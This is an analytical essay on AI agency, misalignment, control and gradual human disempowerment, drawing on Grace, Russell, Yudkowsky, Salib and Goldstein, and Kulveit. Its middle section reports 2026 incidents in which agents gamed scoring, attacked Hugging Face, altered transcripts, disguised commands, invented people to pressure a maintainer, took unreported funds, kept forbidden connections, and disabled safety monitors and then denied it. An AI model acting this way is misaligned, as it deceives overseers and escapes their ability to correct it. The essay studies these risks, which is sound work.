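Businesses want agents so that they can hand over an objective and let the system work out the steps. Grace argues that this demand has a limit, because if a system that pursues its objective without restraint does great damage, the customer suffers some of it and has reason to buy a more restrained one. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. She imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable much as a person with that job would.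 It makes plans and predicts what competitors will do, but it does not invent a technology to manipulate everybody's brain. She admits that customers would probably still choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

Some researchers expect systems to become more like maximisers by themselves, because inconsistent preferences waste effort, which gives an agent a reason to correct them. Grace doubts that the corrections would always work. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it ranks oranges above pears in one comparison and below them in another, so it decides to value the two equally. Its preferences are still circular. She grants that such failures are probably rarer than successes.

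Part of her case is out of date. One of the futures she sketched in 2022 had little demand for agents, with most customers wanting systems that turn an input into an output, as a picture generator does. Companies have since put a great deal of effort into agents, so commercial demand is evidently strong. But her prediction that people would hesitate to hand important work to systems whose values they could not check has held up. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true*, several US banks are reportedly restricting what their own agents can access and reviewing how to stop them.

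Grace also points out that taking over the world makes sense only for an agent with long-term goals. A person who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not spend the game raising money for better training. People seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so they may have little reason to train AI to do so. This is a good objection to the idea that every agent would seek unlimited resources, but an agent with an afternoon-long task could still benefit from preventing someone from switching it off before it finishes.

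Grace next doubts that misalignment, the gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want, has to be catastrophic. People's values also differ from one another, so a small gap need not be a catastrophe. Pessimists reply that leaving out just one value could ruin everything. If boredom were left out, for instance, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but an image generator trained on many photographs hardly ever does. If AI learns human values as well as it has learned faces, the remaining errors might be tolerable.

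This only helps if the system takes on the values it has learned about. A system could know exactly what people want and still pursue something else, just as a fraudster can understand honesty and still deceive people. Grace acknowledges that a system might pretend to have the right goals until it is free to act on its own, and says the gap between its actual goals and the right ones could then be almost any size.

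Even an agent with bad goals would need power to achieve them. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Grace thinks people owe their power more to accumulated knowledge than to individual intelligence, and she also credits cooperation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A single AI system somewhat cleverer than a person should therefore not be able to outdo a whole society. Its owners would also collect its earnings, leaving it with little of its own. But she expects AI systems to be very good at sharing information and coordinating, so a large group of them might be able to outdo a society.

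### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, found that about 1,200 of them set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company whose website stores AI models and data.

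Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers, a narrower motive than the scale of the attack suggests. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they tried to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check their method. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the transcripts because they could not read everything themselves, so the finding on motive is probably sounder than the exact numbers.

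The incident bears on two of Grace's doubts. Short-term goals evidently do not rule out longer joint efforts, since each agent had a short task, yet together they ran projects that outlasted individual agents. Cotra reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that some agents risked failing their own tasks by volunteering for experiments so that the others could learn something. The agents also achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, much as Grace says people do.

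The other large case of that summer came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a computer security exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, went beyond the exercise, although most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

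In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer in charge into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Some instructions wrongly led agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise within its limits, but other agents overstepped the limits even with workable instructions. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents thought the exercise was fictional.

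### A leaky box or a loss of control

LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He blames badly designed test environments and considers such incidents entirely preventable. OpenAI likewise described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

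The evidence supports his view of the agents' motives. Neither investigation found agents that wanted to rule anyone, and AISI attributes the deception in its exercise to the pursuit of the task. But nobody had asked an agent to invent people, and AISI had not forbidden it because it had not thought models with this kind of training needed telling. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

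Russell draws the opposite conclusion from the same motive. In a speech reported by Hindustan Times, he called the July incident a significant loss of control and said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He agrees that they did this to do well in an exam, and their motive worries him because people will give agents goals all the time.

Cotra is even more alarmed. Compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50%" of the way to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company, where they could corrupt the systems meant to find them. But the agents in July made little effort to hide from people, and a sharp rise over half a year is weak evidence about the next half-year,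 so her percentage is best read as a measure of her surprise.

People regained control in both cases, but at different speeds. AISI's agents had been overstepping since 25 July. When an alert came on 28 July, staff stopped every run within an hour. At OpenAI, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. By then, many of the agents' runs had already ended, for reasons the investigators do not know. Neither case amounts to domination, which people could not have reversed. But AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant.

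The incidents also raise a problem for LeCun's turbojet comparison, because repeated correction depends on an accurate record of what went wrong, and jet engines don't tamper with that record. The agents at OpenAI tried to alter their own transcripts, which they expected the scoring program to read. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained a command that the agent had disguised as another one. All the examples they found were small, and the investigators saw through them.

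They also reveal a weakness in the comparison with dog breeding. Human Progress quotes Charles Darwin's remark that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters". Training has the same limit. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, suggested in September 2026 that OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded cheating. If a scoring program fails to detect a cheat, it still gives the reward, which makes the model more likely to cheat that way again. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) describes a case that fits this explanation. An agent took hospital data from a government website that had blocked it, and the AI model that marked its work passed some of the answers without consistently flagging the breach. Bengio's explanation is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, people can fully control which models they release and still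 select for the wrong trait.

### Later findings

OpenAI went on to publish more cases, and by October its list had 19 incidents. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI had identified or published them months later. In one, an agent needed digital test money that was worth nothing outside the test network. *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, in Tom's Guide, recounts how the agent found a stranger's account, asked itself whether using the funds was ethical, decided that the owner had effectively abandoned them, and finished the task. The agent did not mention the source of the money in its final report. This happened in June, and OpenAI discovered it in late September.

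This is an instrumental goal on a very small scale. The agent needed money only for the task, and that is what it used the funds for. Another case fits less well with the view that agents overstep only as far as a task demands. Financiarul reports that an agent kept developing a forbidden internet connection after it had found another way to answer, and even after the task was over.

Some agents stopped themselves. According to Hindustan Times, one of Anthropic's internal models broke into accounts unrelated to its test and then stopped. In a case OpenAI disclosed in November, an agent wrote programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an outsider, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that this behaviour was a side effect of training meant to protect the model against hidden instructions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation that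 tracks reports of such incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the month to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The count also rises when more people use agents or pay attention to them, so the increase does not show that individual agents became less reliable.

The findings most relevant to control concern agents that switched off or weakened the tools meant to catch them misbehaving. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two cases from early October, both during ordinary programming work inside the company. One agent, told not to send messages on the office chat system, took this as permission to turn off alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitor while copying some code and then denied it. OpenAI could not tell whether the models had followed their instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring.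 Clearer instructions might prevent a repeat if the problem was excessive zeal, but a tendency to evade monitoring would require monitors that the agents cannot reach.

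## Why more powerful machines might leave people alone

Suppose that monitoring fails and people come to share the world with AI systems that have their own goals and more power than people have. People's survival would then depend on what those systems had reason to do. The systems might benefit from people, expect to lose too much in a fight, or take no interest in people. Laws might restrain them, or they might care about people. Any of these reasons could keep people alive, but most would do little to keep people in control.

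### Sparrows, owls and jellyfish

Bostrom opens his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable about some sparrows who decide to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant. One sparrow wants to learn how to tame an owl first, but the others think finding one will be hard enough. Bostrom says nobody knows how the story ends, though he plainly expects the reader to fear for the sparrows.

One answer to the fable is that most other pairs of unequal creatures in nature coexist without catastrophe. Some pairs live in mutualism, meaning both sides gain. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Other creatures avoid conflict because keeping away takes less effort than fighting, as when a diver swims around a jellyfish instead of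 trying to kill it. The most common relationship is indifference, like that of most people toward plankton.

On this view, greater ability should not change the odds that machines and people coexist. A more capable machine would be better at killing people, but it would also be better at avoiding them and finding ways to cooperate. The record of nature would then be the best guide to the future, and catastrophes are a small part of that record.

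This is an argument from a base rate, the only kind of analogy that Barnett accepts, but it relies on the wrong cases. Most pairs of species hardly meet, whereas people and AI systems would want the same land, electricity and minerals. The closer comparison is with animals that lived where people wanted to hunt or farm. Many of those animals are gone, including the moa, a giant bird that people hunted to extinction within a couple of centuries of reaching New Zealand. Greater ability also seems to have made extinction more likely, since species have disappeared faster as human farming and industry have grown. A stronger creature might still have reasons for restraint, which are worth separating because they fail in different circumstances.

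### What people could offer

For now, AI systems depend on people to mine metals, run chip factories and repair power lines. A system that got rid of people today would soon stop working. This protection will last until machines can do all of that work, and companies are already building robots that they hope will do much of it.

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes a common objection to hopes for a longer partnership between people and machines. The objection is that we don't trade with ants, because a much stronger creature would simply take what it wanted. Grace thinks ants could do plenty of work worth trading for, such as clearing the insides of pipes, cleaning the outsides of tall buildings and chasing other insects off crops. People cannot take this work by force, which would only let them kill the ants and keep their dirt.

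Grace compares the cost of having ants or a person sweep a small cafeteria. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so $5 a day might be an attractive wage. Meat ants can carry off a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that the crumbs on the cafeteria floor weigh about 50 grams. A human cleaner in the United States costs around $35 an hour. These figures are rough, and the ants would also have to know when the floor was clean and where to put the crumbs. But the trade can't happen anyway, because nobody can tell the ants what the work is or that there is a wage.

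AI systems can talk to people, so a lack of communication would not stop the two from trading. A simple trade needs very little communication. Monkeys in Bali, for example, snatch tourists' belongings and return them for food. Even a creature with no skills has something to offer if it can understand a warning, because it can move out of the way and save a stronger creature the trouble of killing it.

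Grace admits that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything people do. People would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. Offering to move out of the way is also useful only while there is somewhere else to go.

### When an attack pays

A useful partner may still be worth robbing, and a useless one may be too dangerous to attack. Suppose an agent would gain 100 from a successful attack on people and lose 50 from a failed one, while peaceful trade is worth 20 to it. If its chance of success is p, an attack is worth on average

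100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50.

This is less than 20 as long as p is below 70/150, or about 47 per cent.

| Chance of success | Average value of attacking | Value of trading | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −35 | 20 | Trade |
| 30% | −5 | 20 | Trade |
| 45% | 17.5 | 20 | Trade |
| 50% | 25 | 20 | Attack |
| 70% | 55 | 20 | Attack |
| 95% | 92.5 | 20 | Attack |

An agent that acted on these numbers would trade at 45 per cent and attack at 50, even though its goals had not changed and people had not provoked it. A long peace would therefore be weak evidence of what would happen after the agent became stronger.

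As the gap in power grows, people have to offer more to keep the peace. If an attack has a 95 per cent chance of success, trade has to be worth more than 92.5 to the agent to prevent it. But a more capable agent probably also has less use for human help. If trade is worth only 5, the agent attacks once its chance of success passes 37 per cent.

People could also try to make failure worse for the agent. If a failed attack lost it 500 instead of 50, it would keep trading until its chance of success reached about 87 per cent. Rival gangs and nuclear powers avoid all-out war for much the same reason, since even the side that expects to win could lose too much. But this kind of deterrence doesn't work on an agent that is certain to succeed. Only trade worth more than 100 would prevent that agent from attacking.

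### Giving machines the right to make contracts

People who expect an AI system to become stronger every year have a reason to switch it off while they still can. A system that foresees this has a reason to act before they do, even if its chances of success are poor.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, look for a way out of this mutual fear. They treat humanity and a misaligned AI system as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack can simply mean switching the system off or retraining it. The numbers in the table show how well each side achieves its goals.

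| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. It therefore does better by attacking, whatever people do, and the same reasoning applies to people. Each side ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

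Salib and Goldstein think that present law creates the dilemma by making an AI system the property of the company that built it. If a system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The police and the courts would back the company, so the system would have reason to fear them as well. Threatening to punish the system would not deter it, since it already expects to be switched off. A treaty in which both sides promised not to attack would fail too. If one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to enforce it, and perhaps no one would be left to bring a case.

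Salib and Goldstein find that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy, because whatever the right gives to the AI comes out of what people have. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people will keep the bargain only if they are left with more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met with 5,000 to share, but not with 3,999. An AI would also have reason to doubt that people would forever keep a promise that takes so much from them.

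Trade is different because both sides gain from it, but it needs enforcement. A buyer who already has the goods does best by not paying, so a seller who expects this will not deliver. A court can solve this by making the buyer pay. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Without property rights, the AI's owner could seize the computing power afterwards. And if the AI could not sue, people could get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

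In the model, one exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but they can repeat it. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a successful attack. Peace is then the better choice for both, as long as each expects the other to keep it. If one side expects an attack, it still does better to attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000, holding back is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too. If trade is worth 10,000, a likelihood of 17 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would also reassure an AI that people meant to keep the peace.

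The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only for very patient agents. If each exchange is worth a fraction d of the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. An agent that trades once a day could discount the future by about 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but one that trades once a year could discount it by no more than 0.06 per cent a year.

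A more serious problem is that the model treats the gains from an attack as a fixed sum but assumes that trade keeps producing wealth. An AI that won could also keep producing wealth, using the land and power stations it had taken. Trade would be better for it only if people contributed more than it could produce with the resources they used.

Salib and Goldstein accept much the same condition, that human labour has to stay valuable. Like Smith, they think comparative advantage could keep it valuable, provided that AI systems were short of something people don't need. An AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers if it was short of chips, but if it was short of energy, it would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

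They also limit their argument to what they call moderately powerful systems, which could do people great harm but might lose an all-out fight. It does not cover machines that would be sure to win. The range of moderately powerful systems may be wide, and perhaps the first dangerous systems will fall within it.

As evidence that trade discourages violence, Salib and Goldstein point to Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, which have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea, but neither group could have replaced the other with machines.

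Rights would also let AI systems grow rich, and wealth would improve their chances in a conflict with people. So Salib and Goldstein would deny them the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private. The law could also withdraw their other rights if they built up the means to harm people. An AI with property would have something to lose, so courts could fine it. But such rules work only if people can detect violations, and in 2026 some agents were already disguising commands and switching off monitors.

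The law might protect people even if AI systems no longer needed them as trading partners. Many AI systems might need property rules to avoid conflict with one another, and a system that robbed people would weaken a rule that protected its own property. This protection would fail if the systems could agree to exclude people from those rules. European settlers in North America generally respected one another's property while breaking treaties with Native American nations, and their courts kept working.

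### The price of a little sunlight

If trade and law both failed to protect people, they might still hope that machines would leave them alone as too unimportant to bother with. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would not need the Earth. Yudkowsky rejects this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

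He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep the Earth lit, it would have to leave a hole. The share of sunlight it gave up would be

r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10^(−10),

where r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but his wealth alone gives him no reason to hand the money to any particular stranger. He would have to want to.

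People could not count on buying the sunlight either. Yudkowsky compares this plan to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if a biscuit were worth that much to him, he could buy one for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage does not imply that a stronger country gains more from trading with a weaker one than from taking its land.

A machine with modest aims would have no use for all that sunlight. Yudkowsky expects companies to build more ambitious ones, because systems that persist with hard problems make more money. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control interface that someone had left open, started a new copy of the program and made it print the answer.

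This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, and the agents of 2026 went much further. But it doesn't show that a system would want ever more resources, since o1 needed only one answer. Yudkowsky argues that a system with many goals would probably have at least one that it could always advance a little further with more energy. Even if most systems sought few resources, a single ambitious one could take the sunlight. People could therefore rely on indifference only if every sufficiently powerful system continued to seek few resources, or if the systems that did so restrained the others.

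Indifference can also be deadly on a much smaller scale. People clearing land have wiped out rainforest species they had never heard of. Machines taking more land for data centres and solar panels could do the same to people without hostility. They might also be unable to ignore people, because people who can build one superintelligence can build a rival to it.

### Kept because someone likes them

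Sparing people would take few resources, which would be very good news if a superintelligence cared about them even slightly. Yudkowsky notes in the MIRI essay that a human body runs on about 100 watts. Eight billion bodies would need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food and heating homes would take far more, but still only a small share of that sunlight.

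In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that some horses survived the arrival of cars because they were still useful, and others because people liked them. Even fewer would have survived if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not stay useful to a superintelligence, because it would find more efficient uses for the matter and energy that people take up. People's survival would then depend on whether it cared about them, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider unlikely if companies race to build it.

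Most of the early decline in horses came from farmers breeding fewer foals, so the description of their fate as a massive upsurge in death is somewhat misleading. A human population that shrank because people chose to have fewer children would suffer far less than one that machines killed.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also leaves out deterrence and law. That is reasonable for a superintelligence that is certain to win a conflict with people, but not for the weaker systems that may come before it. If people used that earlier period well, they might never have to depend on the goodwill of a machine they could not resist. Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that people who did face such a machine could rely on little except its care for them.

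Such care would be unlikely if machines' goals were random. Yudkowsky points out that if Arnault threw away his fortune $77 at a time on random causes, he would run out after about two billion of them. There are far more possible causes than that, so almost any particular one would get nothing. But AI companies train their systems on human writing and reward them for helping people, so the systems are much more likely to care about people than about a random thing. As Grace's discussion of pretence suggested, it is hard to tell whether training has produced concern for people or only behaviour that looks like it.

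A superintelligence's concern for people would also have to be of the right kind. Pug breeders are fond of pugs, but they have bred the dogs to have such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. A superintelligence that liked people might keep the features it enjoyed and change the rest.

### Doubt or devotion

Russell devotes the last part of *Human Compatible* to a design meant to keep machines beneficial permanently. Such a machine would aim only to satisfy human preferences. It would start out uncertain what those preferences were and learn about them from what people did.

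A small example explains why uncertainty might make such a machine safer. Suppose the machine is considering an action. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance that it would do 15 worth of harm. Acting without asking is worth, on average,

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.

If the owner would switch the machine off whenever the action was harmful, leaving the decision to the owner is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The machine therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, unlike the agent in the last section, which cared only about finishing its task and so had a reason to disable its own.

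However, the machine has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. Suppose it is now 99 per cent sure that the action is good, and that the owner makes the wrong decision one time in twenty. Acting at once is worth 9.75, while leaving the decision to the owner is worth about 9.4, so the machine overrides the owner. This does no harm if the machine is right. But if it has learned people's preferences by a faulty method, it can be confident and wrong, and people would be unable to use the off switch to stop its mistake.

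Designers could make the machine keep some doubt however much it learned, but a machine with too much doubt would keep asking for permission and be of little use. They would also need a way to give a machine this aim, and nobody has yet shown how to do that reliably with a large language model.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton suggested building "maternal instincts" into AI. He could think of only one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, which was a baby controlling its mother. A mother finds it hard to ignore her baby's crying, and she doesn't want to lose the instinct that makes her respond. Hinton hoped that superintelligent machines with a similar instinct would also want to keep it, even if they could remove it.

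Unlike Russell's uncertainty, this kind of devotion would not weaken as the machine learned more about people. It would also protect people from a machine that was certain to win any fight. But Hinton said he did not know how engineers could create it. Natural selection took millions of years to shape maternal care, and even so, mothers in desperate circumstances have abandoned babies they could not feed.

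The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's aim. She wanted AI that preserved people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but the mother decides where they live, what the baby eats and what it may touch. Babies grow up and take over these decisions, but people in the care of a superintelligence might never be able to.

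## How people could lose influence without any takeover

People could become as dependent as a baby even if no machine ever attacked them or broke its instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies, governments and private individuals might hand work to AI one task at a time, each for a sensible reason, until people have little influence over the institutions that run their lives. People might survive this and even live well despite losing control.

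### Why institutions have served people

Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests imperfectly, but they could serve them far worse. They serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, sue and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think another reason is that none of these systems could run without people. A company has to pay wages to get its work done. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Ideas and customs survive only if people repeat them, so those that plainly ruin their followers tend to die out.

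AI could make the economy, government and culture depend less on people. A company whose machines do the work can prosper without employees, and it may come to sell mostly to other automated companies. A government can tax those companies and use machines as clerks and soldiers. AI systems can write the news, songs and political arguments. People would still have their votes and legal rights, but they would have little to withhold, such as labor or taxes, if they were ignored.

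People could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, whether that operator was a tax office or an advertiser.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect a change in one system to speed up change in the others. Automated companies would have more money for lobbying, and a government that depended on their taxes would listen to them. AI-made media could persuade people that it was wise to hand over more decisions, and they would then object less to further automation. The loss of human influence could eventually become practically irreversible, which Kulveit and colleagues would count as an existential catastrophe.

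But systems that reinforce one another can also keep a good situation stable. Prosperous voters keep their government honest, which in turn helps protect their prosperity. Something therefore has to start the decline. Culture seems unlikely to start it, because cheap AI would also let people who wanted to stay in charge produce their own persuasive films and articles. Lost wages are a more plausible trigger, since they would change how governments raise money.

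### A state that lives on AI companies

Suppose a country produces 1,000 a year, of which 600 goes to wages, and the government taxes all income at 30 per cent. Better schools would cost 12 a year and eventually raise wages by 10 per cent. Now suppose AI raises output to 10,000 while wages fall to 100, and the government considers the same schools again.

| | People do most of the work | AI does most of the work |
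|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 100 |
| Government revenue | 300 | 3,000 |
| Extra tax from better schools | 18 | 3 |
| Cost of the schools | 12 | 12 |
| Effect on the budget | +6 | −9 |

In the first case, even a government that cared only about its own budget would build the schools. In the second, the schools would take 0.4 per cent of the government's revenue instead of 4 per cent, but it would lose money on them. It would build them only if voters made it or officials cared. The same is true of clinics and anything else that pays for itself by making workers more productive.

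Such a government would also have less to fear from a strike. If everyone in the first country stopped work, most production would stop. In the second country, a strike might reduce output by only about 1 per cent, provided the machines could run without help.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this country with a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of on its citizens' work. It proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after people. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would make the government depend on AI companies, so it would protect citizens only if they also kept enough power to decide who got the money.

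### What happened in countries with oil

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. The more a country relied on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be, even after he accounted for differences in income. He suggested that oil money let governments keep taxes low, which gave people less reason to demand a say, and spend more on patronage and police.

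Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Many oil states had been autocracies before anyone drilled there. Ross replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over revenues that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If he is right, the timing fits the argument about AI, because oil money could free governments from depending on their citizens only once governments received it. Neither side found that oil regularly brings down rich, established democracies.

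Norway is the usual example of a country that oil did not harm. When companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, its parliament had controlled the government since 1884, and all adults had been able to vote since 1913. Politicians later put the state's oil income into a public fund, and since 2001 they have aimed to spend only the fund's expected return. The fund pays for perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the national budget, and ordinary taxes cover most of the rest.

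Norway's success thus has two possible explanations. It had strong institutions before it had oil, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But its government also never stopped needing taxpayers, because nearly all Norwegians went on working in other industries. An economy that AI had largely automated would lack that protection, so we can't tell from Norway whether good institutions would be enough on their own.

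The Gulf monarchies show that people can have a livelihood without control over their government. Citizens of Qatar get free schooling and health care, and many have well-paid government jobs, but they cannot vote their rulers out. Rulers still have some reason to please them. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, pay and benefits, though his government hardly depended on taxing his subjects' wages. He also sent troops to neighbouring Bahrain, whose government was putting down protests. Fear of revolt can evidently give rulers some of the incentive to provide for citizens that the need for taxes gives them elsewhere, but a government with automated police and soldiers would have less reason to fear a revolt.

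The Gulf is also evidence against the simplest version of the argument. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar, and the country could not run without them, yet they have almost no political power. Employers can replace any one of them, and the state can deport those who complain. Being needed gives people influence only if they can act together to withhold what others need.

### Needing one another less

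Acting together may also become harder. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, an essay based on a ten-minute talk, predicts that advanced AI will make people less dependent on one another. It argues that the greatest effects will come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well" rather than from agents that threaten human survival. The essay is openly speculative, but its concern would apply even if LeCun is right that machines will never want to rule.

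Someone who needs a neighbour's help with a leaking roof has a reason to stay on good terms with him and put up with his opinions. With a capable robot and an AI adviser, she would no longer have that reason. Everyone who made this choice would be better off, but fewer neighbours would know or owe anything to one another. Trade unions, political parties and churches grew partly out of such ties, and people have used these organisations to resist governments and employers. If the ties weakened, people might be less able to organise just when they had less to bargain with.

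However, needing other people less has often made people freer. Earning their own wages let many women leave bad marriages, and public pensions spared old people from depending on their children. People also seek company they don't need, as chess players do when they choose a human opponent over a stronger engine. Nobody knows whether friendships that people merely enjoy would hold a union together as well as shared need once did.

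### Owners, voters and figurehead kings

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* point out that people could lose their jobs and still own the machines. Most shareholders know little about what their companies do from day to day, yet the companies generally earn money for them. In an automated economy, people could also get good advice from AI on how to vote their shares, and could elect governments that protect their property.

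Defenders reply that this requires much more of the state, because people without wages could not support themselves by working if the state stopped protecting their property. These people would also have the least means of pressuring the government, even though they would need it to be reliable more than anyone else.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compared future owners to kings in an interview with Robert Wiblin. A king who once owned everything and held absolute power can become a figurehead who can do very little. Duvenaud imagines a small group of people who still own a machine economy perhaps hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's, but who produce nothing and decide nothing. He doubts that their property rights would necessarily hold, though he grants that they might, and that keeping people alive would be very cheap.

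Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but he can neither set the taxes nor spend the money as he likes. This is good evidence that a title can long outlast the power that went with it. The monarchy's history is poor evidence, however, that people can lose power without a fight. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and his son James II fled the country in 1688 after a Dutch invasion that leading Englishmen had invited. Later monarchs gave up powers knowing what had happened to these two.

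*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the more basic objection that the convincing versions of the story need either misaligned AI or a few people who end up with all the power. Its author guesses that gradual disempowerment in its own right is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. If a handful of people gave the orders, humans would still be in charge rather than machines, but nearly everyone else would have lost control and would have little reason to care about the difference.

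The handful might not stay in charge, either. If rival companies or armies can act faster by leaving more to AI, a leader who insists on deciding things personally may lose to one who doesn't. Some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich for life and left everything to the machines afterwards. Leaders could avoid losing control by agreeing to slow down together, but each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement.

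### Whether loyal assistants would be enough

Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that people could lose influence even if loyal AI assistants helped them see the danger coming and respond to it. He supposes, for illustration, that people now hold 60 per cent of the power to act in the world, companies 20 per cent and states 20 per cent. If everyone gets an assistant, companies and states will get AI too, and they can pay for better systems.

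For now, companies have to rely on human intelligence, so a clever person can sometimes outwit them. If a customer's cheap AI argues with a company's most expensive one, Kulveit expects the customer to lose. A company can also have all its AI systems follow one plan, while millions of personal assistants serve people who want different things. He thinks these assistants would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state committed to strengthening its citizens. He admits that nobody has a good theory of how differences in reasoning power affect bargaining.

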